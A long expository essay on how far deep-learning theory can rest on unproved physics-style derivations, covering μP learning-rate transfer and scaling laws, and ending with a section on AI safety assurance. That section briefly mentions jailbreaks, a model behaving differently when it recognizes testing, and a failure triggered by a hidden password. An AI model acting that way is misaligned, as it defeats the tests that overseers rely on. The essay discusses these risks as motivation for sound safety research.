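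Gordon's comparison inequality, from the 1980s, does not need convexity, but it gives a bound in only one direction. Maillard and colleagues used it for ReLU layers. In the 2010s, Mihailo Stojnic and then Christos Thrampoulidis and coauthors showed that convexity gives the bound in the other direction. Gerbelot and colleagues credit this approach with extending exact error formulas to a large set of convex losses on Gaussian data. They needed AMP for their own theorem because their data matrices are rotationally invariant but not necessarily Gaussian.

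The min-max theorem is better evidence for the value of proofs in general than for the value of proving known results, because Gordon was studying the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, not a physicist's formula. His inequality is still closely related to Guerra's bound, since one can prove it by interpolating between the two problems it compares. The method also depends on the theorem, because without it nobody would have a reason to replace a matrix with two vectors. A physicist could reach the same error formulas with replicas, though, so users gain only a shorter and safer derivation.

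### Tensor Programs and the width of a network

Greg Yang adapted Bolthausen's conditioning technique to deep learning in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019). A neural network computes its output with each weight matrix and its gradients with the transpose, so it reuses the same random numbers much as AMP does. Yang removed Bayati and Montanari's smoothness assumption, which would have excluded the ReLU because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1. In *Tensor Programs I* (2019), he credits the conditioning step to Bolthausen and to Bayati and Montanari.

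A tensor program is a list of instructions, such as multiplying by a weight matrix or applying a function to every entry. *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2021) explains that one program describes networks of the same design at every width, where width is the number of units in a hidden layer. A result called the master theorem gives the limit as the width grows. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) uses this method for new proofs of the Marchenko-Pastur law and of the semicircle law, which describes the eigenvalues of symmetric random matrices. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) reuses the technique of conditioning on the variables computed earlier to get quantitative versions of the limits.

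The best-known application concerns the learning rate, the step size of training. Developers want to find a good learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. This usually fails, and a two-layer linear network shows why. Suppose the network has N hidden units and outputs (v·u)x for an input number x, where u and v are its two layers of weights. In the standard setup, the entries of u start with variance 1 and those of v with variance 1/N. One training step with learning rate 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ is a number of ordinary size that depends on the data. This changes the output by about θ|u|²x, which is roughly θNx, or 1,000θx for a network with 1,000 hidden units.

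Dividing the learning rate by N prevents this, but the change in u then contributes only θ|v|²x/N, or about θx/N, so the first layer hardly learns. The maximal-update parameterization, or μP, sets a separate learning rate for each layer. The entries of v start with variance 1/N², and the learning rates are N for u and 1/N for v. The developer tunes a common factor that multiplies both rates. The change in each layer now contributes about θx at any width, so the best common factor should not change much as the network grows.

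This calculation needs only the law of large numbers. The theorems extend it from one step of a toy network to any fixed number of steps of almost any design. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also describe a classification in which every scaling that neither explodes nor leaves the network trivial either freezes the hidden features or lets them evolve, as μP does. This rules out a third possibility, which no single calculation could do. μP probably did not depend on the theorems. Simon and colleagues credit it to Yang and Edward Hu in 2021 and also to Mario Geiger and coauthors, whose paper appeared in a physics journal in 2020.

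### What learning-rate transfer owes to the theorem

Yang, Hu and coauthors tested the method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) and called it the "first major practical payoff" of the theory. For a small image classifier, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 with the standard setup, but stayed the same under μP. Their largest test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They tuned a smaller version with about 40 million parameters, which took 7% as much compute as training the large model, and then trained the large model with the same settings. It reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with OpenAI's original settings.

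The researchers reported two flaws in that comparison. The new run used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model used higher numerical precision because it otherwise kept diverging. A test with BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, was more convincing. Settings from a 13-million-parameter model lowered its test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, while transferring settings the same way without μP made training diverge.

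Developers have since used the method for ordinary language models and tried it on mixture-of-experts models, in which each input activates only part of the network. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research finding that the method works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

The theorems do not explain why transfer is useful, which *Tensor Programs V* already called a puzzle. For transfer to be useful, the small network must be wide enough that its best learning rate is close to the limit, but its loss must still be far from the limit, because otherwise the large network would be unnecessary. A limit theorem without rates cannot show that such a width exists. Simon and colleagues therefore write that the theory "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness".

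Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out the missing condition. Suppose that as the width N grows, the loss approaches its limit like N^(−a) and the best learning rate approaches its limit like N^(−b). Near its minimum the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so using the small network's rate adds about N^(−2b) to the loss. Transfer beats tuning the large network directly only if 2b exceeds a. They proved this for the penalty λ in random-feature regression, where a tenfold increase in width reduces the gap between the loss and its limit tenfold and the loss added by transfer at least a hundredfold. Their proof uses exact error formulas in the high-dimensional limit.

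μP alone does not ensure fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to decide whether a random point lies outside a ball, and its best learning rate converged too slowly for transfer to pay off. Transfer was nearly perfect for a small language model trained with the common optimizer Adam but noticeably worse with a newer one, Muon. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, a paper of September 2026, takes up another gap, the case in which training time grows along with width. It also mentions a theorem by Hayou that the best learning rate converges in deep linear networks, which still leaves open whether it converges fast enough.

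Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, list three assumptions behind μP that fail in practice. The theory holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, but real networks train for far more steps than they have units per layer. It assumes that weight updates align fully with the activations they act on, but they never do. It also holds the data set fixed, but developers usually enlarge it along with the model.

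For a language model trained with the optimizer AdamW, μP differs from the standard setup in four ways. Kalra and Barkeshli tried all 16 combinations of these changes and found that nearly all the benefit comes from μP's higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns each word or word fragment into a vector. This layer looks up a vector instead of adding up N terms, so dividing its learning rate by N makes it learn far too slowly. *Tensor Programs V* had already pointed out that word embeddings barely learn when one lowers the rate for the whole network. A developer can get this benefit from one line of the scaling calculation, without using the limit theorems.

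The extension from width to depth also relied on calculation. In 2022 Yang, Hu and coauthors had only experimental evidence that settings carry over to deeper networks, and transfer failed for one common arrangement of the layers. In 2023 Blake Bordelon and coauthors extended learning-rate transfer to depth with dynamical mean-field theory, a physicist's method related to the cavity method, and Yang and coauthors published their own extension. Both divide each layer's contribution by the square root of the depth, which is 10 for a network of 100 layers. Later work divides by the depth itself. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two rules, and that it is not yet clear which limit is more important to study.

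## How far deep-learning theory can rest on unproved derivations

Physicists helped extend learning-rate transfer to deeper networks by calculation, and some theorists want to build much of deep-learning theory this way. They derive a formula with the best approximations they have, test it on trained networks, and treat the proof as something that can come later. Their case rests on three premises:

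1. Researchers can measure every weight and gradient of a network, so experiments can do the work of proofs.
2. Proofs exist only for simplified models, which differ from real networks by more than any likely derivation error.
3. Average-case predictions have described networks better than worst-case bounds.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues proposed a theory that they call learning mechanics. It should predict how a network trains, what its hidden layers represent and how well it performs. The name refers to branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise predict averages over many weights and examples.

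The group wants the theory to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions and state where it stops applying. But they expect it to rely on well-tested approximations, and they advise newcomers to run experiments often and to value a useful idea above a difficult theorem. They accept unproved assumptions about weights and training for now, but want later work to explain them from first principles. A heuristic derivation could explain them as well as a proof could.

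Ren (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, distinguishes "math-like" theory, which proves guarantees under stated assumptions, from "physics-like" theory, which uses approximate models if they help explain and predict what networks do. Ren considers both essential but thinks that fast-moving subjects need physics-like theory. Ren's example is the fine-tuning of language models. TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, had strong guarantees, and its successor PPO kept similar ones. DPO, from 2023, trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, and matches PPO only in an ideal setting. Researchers then published more than a dozen variants of DPO and a related method, GRPO, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Many of them work even though they violate assumptions of the older theory. A theorist who spent two years on a proof about one variant would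 probably finish after developers had moved on to other methods.

Ren's method follows training one step at a time. To first order in the learning rate, training on one example changes the network's answer to another by the product of three factors: the similarity of the two examples, a normalization, and the gap between the prediction and its target. Researchers can adapt this formula to a new fine-tuning method much faster than they can adapt a convergence proof.

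Ali Rahimi, one of the inventors of random-feature models, argued for stricter standards in a 2017 talk. He compared machine learning to alchemy and wanted systems that affect health care and public debate to rest on rigorous knowledge. Yann LeCun objected that engineers should not give up methods that work just because theory can't yet explain them. But Rahimi was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems, not complete proofs about large networks. Simon and colleagues recommend something similar, and they still describe the training of large models as more alchemy than science.

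### What measurement can settle

The best evidence that experiments can replace proofs comes from gradient descent on the full training set. Suppose the loss along one direction is aw²/2. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηa)w, so w shrinks if the curvature a is below 2/η and oscillates with growing size if a is above 2/η. The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and coauthors found that training typically raises the sharpness to about 2/η and then keeps it there. The sharpness settles near 200 with a learning rate of 0.01 and near 100 with a learning rate of 0.02.

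This prediction has no adjustable parameter, and the experiment is easy to repeat. In a later calculation that keeps the third-order terms of the loss, growing oscillations push the weights toward regions of lower curvature, which explains the plateau. But theorists have a proof of the initial rise in sharpness only for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. For realistic networks, researchers have observed the rise but have no quantitative explanation for it, so nobody can derive its speed in advance.

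Researchers can record every weight in a network but not the distribution that produced the data, and every formula for the test error depends on that distribution. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that data distributions have defied simple characterization.

Researchers also have to choose what to measure, and Huang and Deng point out that sharpness can mislead. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but increases the curvature along the outgoing weights 100-fold. Whether flat minima generalize better can therefore depend on how the weights are scaled.

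Something similar happened to the information bottleneck, which Ren lists as an example of physics-like theory. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that hidden layers compress information about their input late in training, and linked this to good generalization. A year later Andrew Saxe and coauthors found that the compression depended on the type of unit and largely disappeared with ReLUs. The measured values also depended on how researchers grouped activations into bins. More recently, researchers have reported that large networks trained on different data develop similar internal representations. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this result depends crucially on the measure of similarity.

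Researchers found the problem with the information bottleneck through further experiments, without needing a proof. This partly supports the first premise. Errors are easier to find when measurements are easy to make, provided that someone varies the unrecognized conditions on which the result depends.

### When agreement with an experiment is weak evidence

A formula can agree with data because someone fitted it to the data. Large networks follow scaling laws, in which the test loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of computation. One proposed explanation gives an exponent of about 4/D, where D is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and coauthors measured an exponent of 0.076 for the number of weights in language models, which would imply that D is about 53. If a theorist infers D from the exponent, the formula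 agrees by construction, so testing it requires measuring D separately.

Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet reliably predict scaling-law exponents from the data and the architecture across realistic settings, although recent work that starts from the statistics of language has made progress. They call such a prediction a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and learning mechanics, which they support, has not yet passed it.

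Even an excellent fit can be a poor guide to larger networks. Let N be the size of a network relative to the smallest one tested, and compare two formulas for the loss:

N^(−0.08) and 0.3 + 0.7·N^(−0.126).

Between N = 1 and N = 100 they never differ by more than about 1%, which noise could easily hide. At N = 1,000,000 the first gives 0.33 and the second 0.42. An experiment over the smaller range can't show whether the loss has a floor of 0.3, and developers extrapolate when the larger experiment is too expensive. A limit theorem without error bounds wouldn't settle this either.

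Small experiments are the ones theorists can repeat often, but Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. If a formula fails on a small network, its supporters can therefore blame the network's size. They need a way to tell an ordinary finite-size correction from a wrong theory.

Much of the theory assumes that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They propose that it could be refuted by showing that finite size gives a general benefit that nothing else can provide. The choice of limit also matters, because a network of infinite width can fit any fixed data set perfectly. Theorists therefore cannot use this limit to describe how the loss depends on network size, and have to let data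 and size grow together instead, as in the high-dimensional limit.

Derivation errors and model errors can also cancel. Suppose a theorist studying least squares with 100 inputs assumes label noise of variance 1 when the true variance is 0.5, and also uses the classical formula vd/n when the correct formula for many inputs is vd/(n − d). Here v is the noise variance, d is the number of inputs and n is the number of samples. The first mistake raises the predicted error, and the second lowers it.

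| Examples | Classical formula, wrong noise | Correct formula, wrong noise | True excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 120 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 2.63 |

In an experiment with 200 examples, the wrong formula would look better because its two errors nearly cancel. With 120 examples, its prediction is too low by a factor of three. The correct formula's prediction is too high by a factor of about two in both rows, and this consistent error suggests that the noise variance is the cause. A correct derivation makes it easier to find what is wrong with the model.

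### Correct theorems about the wrong network

The second premise is most convincing for very wide networks. Suppose a network sums the outputs of N hidden units and divides by √N. With N = 10,000, moving every weight by about 0.01 can change the output by about 1, because 10,000 small changes add up. So the network can learn while each weight hardly moves. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and coauthors proved that, as the width goes to infinity, training becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

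The theorem is right, and the theory accurately predicts the test error of such linearized networks. But their hidden features barely change during training, whereas useful networks adapt their features to the task. Because the model leaves out this adaptation, the kernel theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

But model errors and derivation errors, which the premise treats as separate, are sometimes hard to tell apart. An influential line of work compares the loss of a deep network with the energy of a spin glass and concludes that poor local minima are rare. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, reports that the loss "was found to be mathematically equivalent" to the energy of a spherical spin glass, provided the squared weights have a fixed sum. Huang and Deng add that the comparison assumes independent variables and redundant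 parameters, and that nobody has verified these assumptions for practical architectures.

The independence assumption is strong. With three layers and 1,000 values for each index, the spin glass has a billion independent random couplings. In the network, the corresponding couplings are the entries of the input, repeated along many paths. This difference is a model error if the theorist claims only to study a spin glass, but an unproved step in the derivation if the claim is about the network. Either way, a proof for the network would have to deal with it.

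Derivation errors are not always small. The incorrect 2016 formula for matrix factorization was off by about 14% in one case. Some proofs also cover realistic network designs. Huang and Deng describe a theorem by Quynh Nguyen about deep networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLUs. If such a network has enough parameters for its training set, then for any given loss level, all weight settings with a loss below it form one connected region. The theorem rules out isolated valleys without using spin-glass theory, though it doesn't show whether training finds a good solution.

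### Average-case predictions can have proofs too

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and coauthors trained standard image classifiers on photographs from ten classes, first with the correct labels and then with random ones. The networks could fit both sets of labels. With random labels, the training error was almost zero, but the test error was about 90%. A worst-case bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, so it can't guarantee a small test error for the correct ones.

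Average-case theory avoids this by making assumptions about the labels. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it doesn't justify doing without proofs. Cheng and Montanari proved finite-size bounds for an average-case formula in ridge regression, and the theorems on generalized linear models also concern average-case formulas. The third premise therefore supports studying the average case but doesn't settle how rigorously to justify the results.

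Worst-case bounds have also improved. Newer ones depend on how much the trained network can be compressed, not just on its number of weights. In 2025, Marc Finzi and coauthors published such bounds for language models.

### A formula for networks as wide as their input

Theorists have long wanted to know how well anyone could learn from a network whose hidden layer grows with its input. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that answers this for one such network. The paper is a detailed example of how researchers now combine heuristics, simulations and partial proofs.

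The teacher has d inputs and one hidden layer of m units, and κ = m/d stays fixed as both grow. Each unit squares the inner product of its weights and the input. The label is the average of these squares, with some noise. The inputs and the teacher's weights are Gaussian, and the setting is Bayes-optimal. With d = 200 and m = 100, the teacher has 20,000 weights. Hugo Cui and coauthors had used the replica method in 2023 to find that no student can do better than linear regression if the number of examples is only proportional to d. Maillard and colleagues therefore studied n = αd² examples.

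The squares make the problem tractable because

Σ (w_k·x)² = xᵀ(Σ w_k w_kᵀ)x.

Each label is therefore a linear function of the entries of the matrix S = (1/m) Σ w_k w_kᵀ, with the known products x_i x_j as coefficients. Without noise, the lowest possible error is 2ακ/q, where q solves

1 − 2α = (4π²/3q) ∫ μ(y)³ dy.

Here μ is the eigenvalue density of S plus a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix of variance 1/q. The error is scaled so that a student without data has error 1.

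The formula also shows when learning becomes perfect. The error goes to zero as q grows, and the added noise then disappears. If there are fewer hidden units than inputs, a fraction 1 − κ of the eigenvalues of S is zero. In this limit only these eigenvalues contribute to the right-hand side, and their contribution is (1 − κ)². Perfect learning therefore starts at

α = κ − κ²/2.

For d = 200 and m = 100, this means 15,000 examples. Counting unknowns gives almost the same number, 15,050. There are 20,000 weights, but rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves S unchanged, which removes 4,950 unknowns.

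This agreement is only weak evidence, since the incorrect formula for matrix factorization had matched a similar count. Maillard and colleagues had better checks. For very small κ, their result matches a separate calculation that starts with a fixed number of hidden units and then lets that number grow. When there are at least as many hidden units as inputs, the result agrees with a theorem by David Gamarnik and coauthors, which guarantees perfect recovery from d(d + 1)/2 examples.

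They labeled the general result a "Claim" and derived it with replicas. They also considered it important to give a mathematically sounder route, and outlined a proof in three steps:

1. Replace the products x_i x_j, after subtracting their means, with independent Gaussian numbers. This is a form of Gaussian equivalence, and they stated it as a conjecture.
2. Find the free energy of the resulting regression problem. Barbier and coauthors had proved the formula for unknowns that are independent, but the entries of S depend on one another, so this step was also a conjecture.
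3. Solve the problem of removing Gaussian noise from S. They proved this step, using the theorem of Guionnet and Zeitouni that had also helped to expose the matrix-factorization error.

For the simulations, they designed an algorithm that combines AMP with the best possible correction of the eigenvalues of S. They ran it with κ = 0.5 at d = 100 and d = 200, with and without noise, and averaged eight runs per point. They describe the agreement with the formula as excellent even at these moderate sizes. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and they found no hard phase.

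The runs used the real products x_i x_j, so they tested more than the algebra. But an algorithm that reaches a certain error shows only that the lowest possible error is no higher. It can't rule out a better student, so the runs tested only half of the claim. In matrix factorization, the true minimum was below the predicted one, which is the kind of mistake a successful algorithm can't rule out.

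*Fundamental limits of matrix sensing*, published in 2025 by Yizhou Xu, Maillard, Zdeborová and Krzakala, soon confirmed the heuristic formula. It proves the two conjectured steps for a broader class of problems and lists the quadratic network among its applications.

The proof still covers a narrow model. Guilhem Semerjian conjectured in 2024 that the formula for removing noise from S stays the same if the teacher's weights are independent but not Gaussian. Maillard and colleagues expected their result to extend to this case, but noted that findings by Francesco Camilli and Marc Mézard had put the conjecture in dispute. If the units cube their inputs instead of squaring them, the matrix S becomes a three-dimensional table of high rank. In 2024, Maillard and colleagues considered how best to remove noise from such a table a completely open question. A ReLU would be harder still. Barbier and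 coauthors took up networks with several layers in *Statistical physics of deep learning* in October 2025.

The proved formula also describes a student that averages over all weights compatible with the data, whereas developers run gradient descent from one random start. In Maillard and colleagues' experiments without noise, a single run gave almost exactly twice the lowest possible error. At κ = 0.5 and α = 0.35, where the formula gives a minimum error of about 0.05, a single run's error would be about 0.10. Averaging the predictions from 64 random starts brought the error close to the minimum.

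This would make sense if gradient descent drew its solution at random from the Bayesian posterior, because the teacher is also a typical draw from the posterior, and the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Maillard and colleagues conjecture that this is what happens, although the problem isn't convex. Their evidence is error measurements at d = 100 and d = 200, which would be the same for any other distribution with the same mean and total spread. The pattern does not hold with noisy labels. In their noisy experiment, every start led to the same solution above α of about 0.3, so averaging no longer helped and the error stayed above the minimum.

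## What changes when the theory is meant to support AI safety

The formula for quadratic networks gives an average error over random inputs, as do nearly all the formulas that physicists have derived for learning systems. The average is the right quantity for most engineering purposes, but safety claims often concern very rare failures, inputs that an adversary or the system itself picks out, and situations that nobody can test in advance. Experiments, which theorists usually rely on in place of a proof, help less in these cases, but the assumptions that a proof would need are also harder to state.

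### Average errors and rare failures

Suppose a theory predicts that a system fails on one input in a thousand, and the prediction is accurate to within 1%. A physicist would be pleased with that accuracy, but the true failure rate could differ from the prediction by as much as 10^(−5). If the system may take a catastrophic action at most once in a billion uses, this error is ten thousand times the tolerance of 10^(−9). At a billion uses a day, it amounts to 10,000 failures a day, and the prediction would be equally accurate even if all of them were catastrophic.

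Aviation regulators tolerate a rate of about 10^(−9) per flight hour for failures that would destroy an aircraft. Direct testing can rarely establish a rate this low, because a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10^(−9).

A calculation that works well for typical inputs can also be far off for rare ones. Suppose a system fails when an internal score exceeds 6, and a theorist treats the score as Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predicted failure rate is 10^(−9). If the standard deviation is really 1.1, the rate is about 2.5 × 10^(−8), 25 times higher. The same mistake changes the probability of a score above 1 only from 16% to 18%.

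Even a tiny failure rate gives little protection against an adversary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model can receive about 10^94 different 20-token prompts. A failure rate of 10^(−9) leaves about 10^85 prompts that cause a failure, and an attacker needs only one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of jailbreaks, which are otherwise very rare inputs that become common because people design them to get around a model's safety training.

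If a model recognizes when someone is testing it and behaves differently, its failure rate in tests is a poor guide to its failure rate in real use, however many tests the developer runs. A theorem that assumes the same distribution of inputs in both situations doesn't help.

### Requiring a proof of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a safety specification, which states what must not happen, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The paper also accepts some comparable forms of assurance.

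For example, suppose an AI system controls a drug pump and decides every hour how much of the drug to give. The patient must never have more than 10 mg in the body. The world model assumes that the body removes at least 20% of the drug each hour and that the pump cannot deliver more than 2 mg per hour. A patient with at most 10 mg has at most 8 mg left after an hour, and so at most 10 mg after the next dose. If the patient starts within the limit, the level never exceeds it. The proof makes no assumption about how the AI system chooses the doses, so it holds even if the system is trying to do harm.

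The guarantee rules out errors in the derivation, but nobody can prove that the world model is right. A patient with failing kidneys may remove only 5% of the drug per hour, and the level can then climb toward 40 mg even though every step of the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. That caution can make a system less useful. To allow for patients who remove only 5%, the pump's limit would have to fall to 0.5 mg per hour. A patient who removes 40% would then settle at no more than 1.25 mg, which may be too little for the drug to work. For a system that writes software or talks to millions of people, a cautious world model would have to describe the internet or human psychology. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that, for reasons like these, formal proofs cannot give strong guarantees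 about the physical world.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, and other researchers proposed using many world models instead of one. Their method weights each model by how well it fits the data and rejects an action if any model that is still plausible predicts harm. For the pump, it would consider several removal rates until measurements ruled some out. The bounds still assume that the true world model is among the candidates. AI systems can now write many proofs, so the verifier may become the easiest part to supply, but this does little to improve the world model.

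### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, wants to make heuristic reasoning itself precise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating two quantities as independent unless someone gives an argument that they are not. A heuristic estimator would take a precisely defined quantity and a list of such arguments, and return a best guess of the quantity's value. The paper lists properties an estimator should have, and leaves finding one with all of them as an open problem.

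A network with two units shows how the method works. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent standard Gaussian inputs, and let the units compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ + x₃. Each unit is positive half the time, so the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1/4 that both are. Someone then points out that both units use x₁, which gives them a correlation of ρ = 1/2. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the probability is

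1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 1/3 here. The first estimate was too low by a quarter.

The error is much larger for a rare event. Each unit exceeds 6 with probability 1.1 × 10^(−5), so assuming independence gives a probability of 1.2 × 10^(−10) for both doing so. The true probability is about 1.2 × 10^(−7), roughly a thousand times higher. The 2016 formula for matrix factorization also neglected correlations, but a similar omission could cause a much larger error in an estimate of a rare failure.

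*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also requires that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that arguments like the one about x₁ would raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate before seeing them.

Wu and Hilton tried the presumption of independence on language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random text from eight distributions and asked how often the model would choose a particular token next. They selected tokens whose probabilities, measured from about 4.3 billion samples, were between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to estimate such small probabilities.

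The independence method splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing the first part of each sample with the second part of every sample turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling instead searches for inputs that make the token likely, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. Both methods beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was generally more accurate.

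Wu and Hilton remain interested in the less accurate method because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password of 20 random characters, a search will almost certainly miss the password. A method that analyzes the model's internal activity might not need the password, although the experiments on small models don't show that it could detect this kind of failure.

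*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10^(−9) is the product of nine probabilities of 1/10, each the chance of reaching a higher score after reaching the previous one. This requires a score that rises gradually as the model approaches failure, and there may be no such score when a secret password triggers the failure. The paper also introduces a new way of grading these estimates, because an underestimate can miss a real danger and an overestimate can cause a false alarm.

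### Wide random networks without sampling

The clearest success of the heuristic approach concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it. They describe each layer's activity by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the activity is from Gaussian. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants and ignores those above some order K. This generalizes the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues (2022) had already introduced a simple version, which they considered inadequate as a general estimator.

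Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the required error is small enough. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, they did worse than sampling.

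They also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Given the computing time needed to sample 5,695 inputs, the algorithm's typical error was below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10^(−6). Sampling that many inputs is useless at such low probabilities because it will almost never produce an output above the threshold.

The error analysis was essential to the design. In a network of width n, the covariance of two different units is typically of order 1/√n, so leaving out its higher powers adds little error. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network grows. An algorithm that treats the two cases alike therefore makes an error that stays the same size at every width. Wu and colleagues found two corrections through this analysis, and when they removed them in an experiment, the error stopped falling with width, as predicted. Without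 the analysis, a theorist might have concluded that the whole idea fails.

These results don't yet apply to the networks people use. Training selects weights that work well together, so independence is a poor starting assumption for a trained network. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random remainder, but they have not worked the idea out, and they think it will require access to the training history. When they used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate a random one, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the algorithm's guarantees hold only for random weights.

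In the longer term, they hope to train a model against the estimate, so that it learns to avoid a dangerous event that never happens during training. But a heuristic estimate is not an upper bound. If the estimator overlooks a correlation, training may lower the estimate by strengthening that correlation, while the real danger stays the same or grows.

### Proofs about small trained networks

Compact proofs start from the weights of a trained network, so they avoid assumptions about how training selected them. Researchers first work out how the network performs its task, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They then write a program that uses this explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the proof as a test of the explanation, since a good explanation should lead to a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

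Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved performance bounds for one-layer transformers that output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the network on all of them is one proof. A shorter proof can use the explanation that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. For each possible largest number, one calculates how much the others could interfere in the worst case. This avoids running the network on most inputs, but the bound is looser because the worst cases for different parts of the network may not occur together.

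This loss can grow quickly with the size of the network. Suppose an explanation accounts for everything in a layer except a leftover matrix of 500 rows and columns, with entries of ±0.01 in no visible pattern. If the layer's inputs are all ±1, the leftover matrix could change an output by up to 5. In practice, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is about 0.22. A proof must use the worst-case value of 5 unless it includes a detailed analysis of the leftover matrix, which makes it longer. After four such layers, the worst case is 625 and the typical value is 0.0025.

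Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless errors and consider their accumulation a key obstacle. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for the typical case, but this would return to the Alignment Research Center's program and its problem with rare failures. They report that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and coauthors later applied the method to small networks that multiply elements of a finite group. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. That is good progress in interpretability, but a 95% bound still allows errors on up to 5% of inputs, fifty million times a tolerance of 10^(−9).

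### Singular learning theory and learning mechanics as guides

A theory can also be useful for safety without providing any guarantee, if it tells researchers what to examine. Some safety researchers use singular learning theory in this way. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. For a Bayesian student with n examples, the negative logarithm of the partition function in some region of weights is approximately

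nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss per example in the region. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of weights. In singular models it can be much smaller.

A smaller λ means that a larger share of the weight settings is nearly as good as the best one. For example, if two weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, the loss w₁² + w₂², which has λ = 1, is below one millionth with a probability of about 0.00008%. For the loss w₁²w₂², which has λ = 1/2, the probability is about 0.8%, ten thousand times higher, because either weight can be almost anything if the other is close to zero.

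The formula predicts sudden changes as the number of examples grows. If one region has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example but a λ that is higher by 5, the student stays in the other region until 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about 4,200 examples, and then switches. Safety researchers would like to know when such a switch happens, because two solutions with almost the same training loss can behave differently in a new situation. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Jesse Hoogland and coauthors argued in 2025 that alignment depends on understanding how training data shape a network's internal structure, and used singular learning theory as a starting point.

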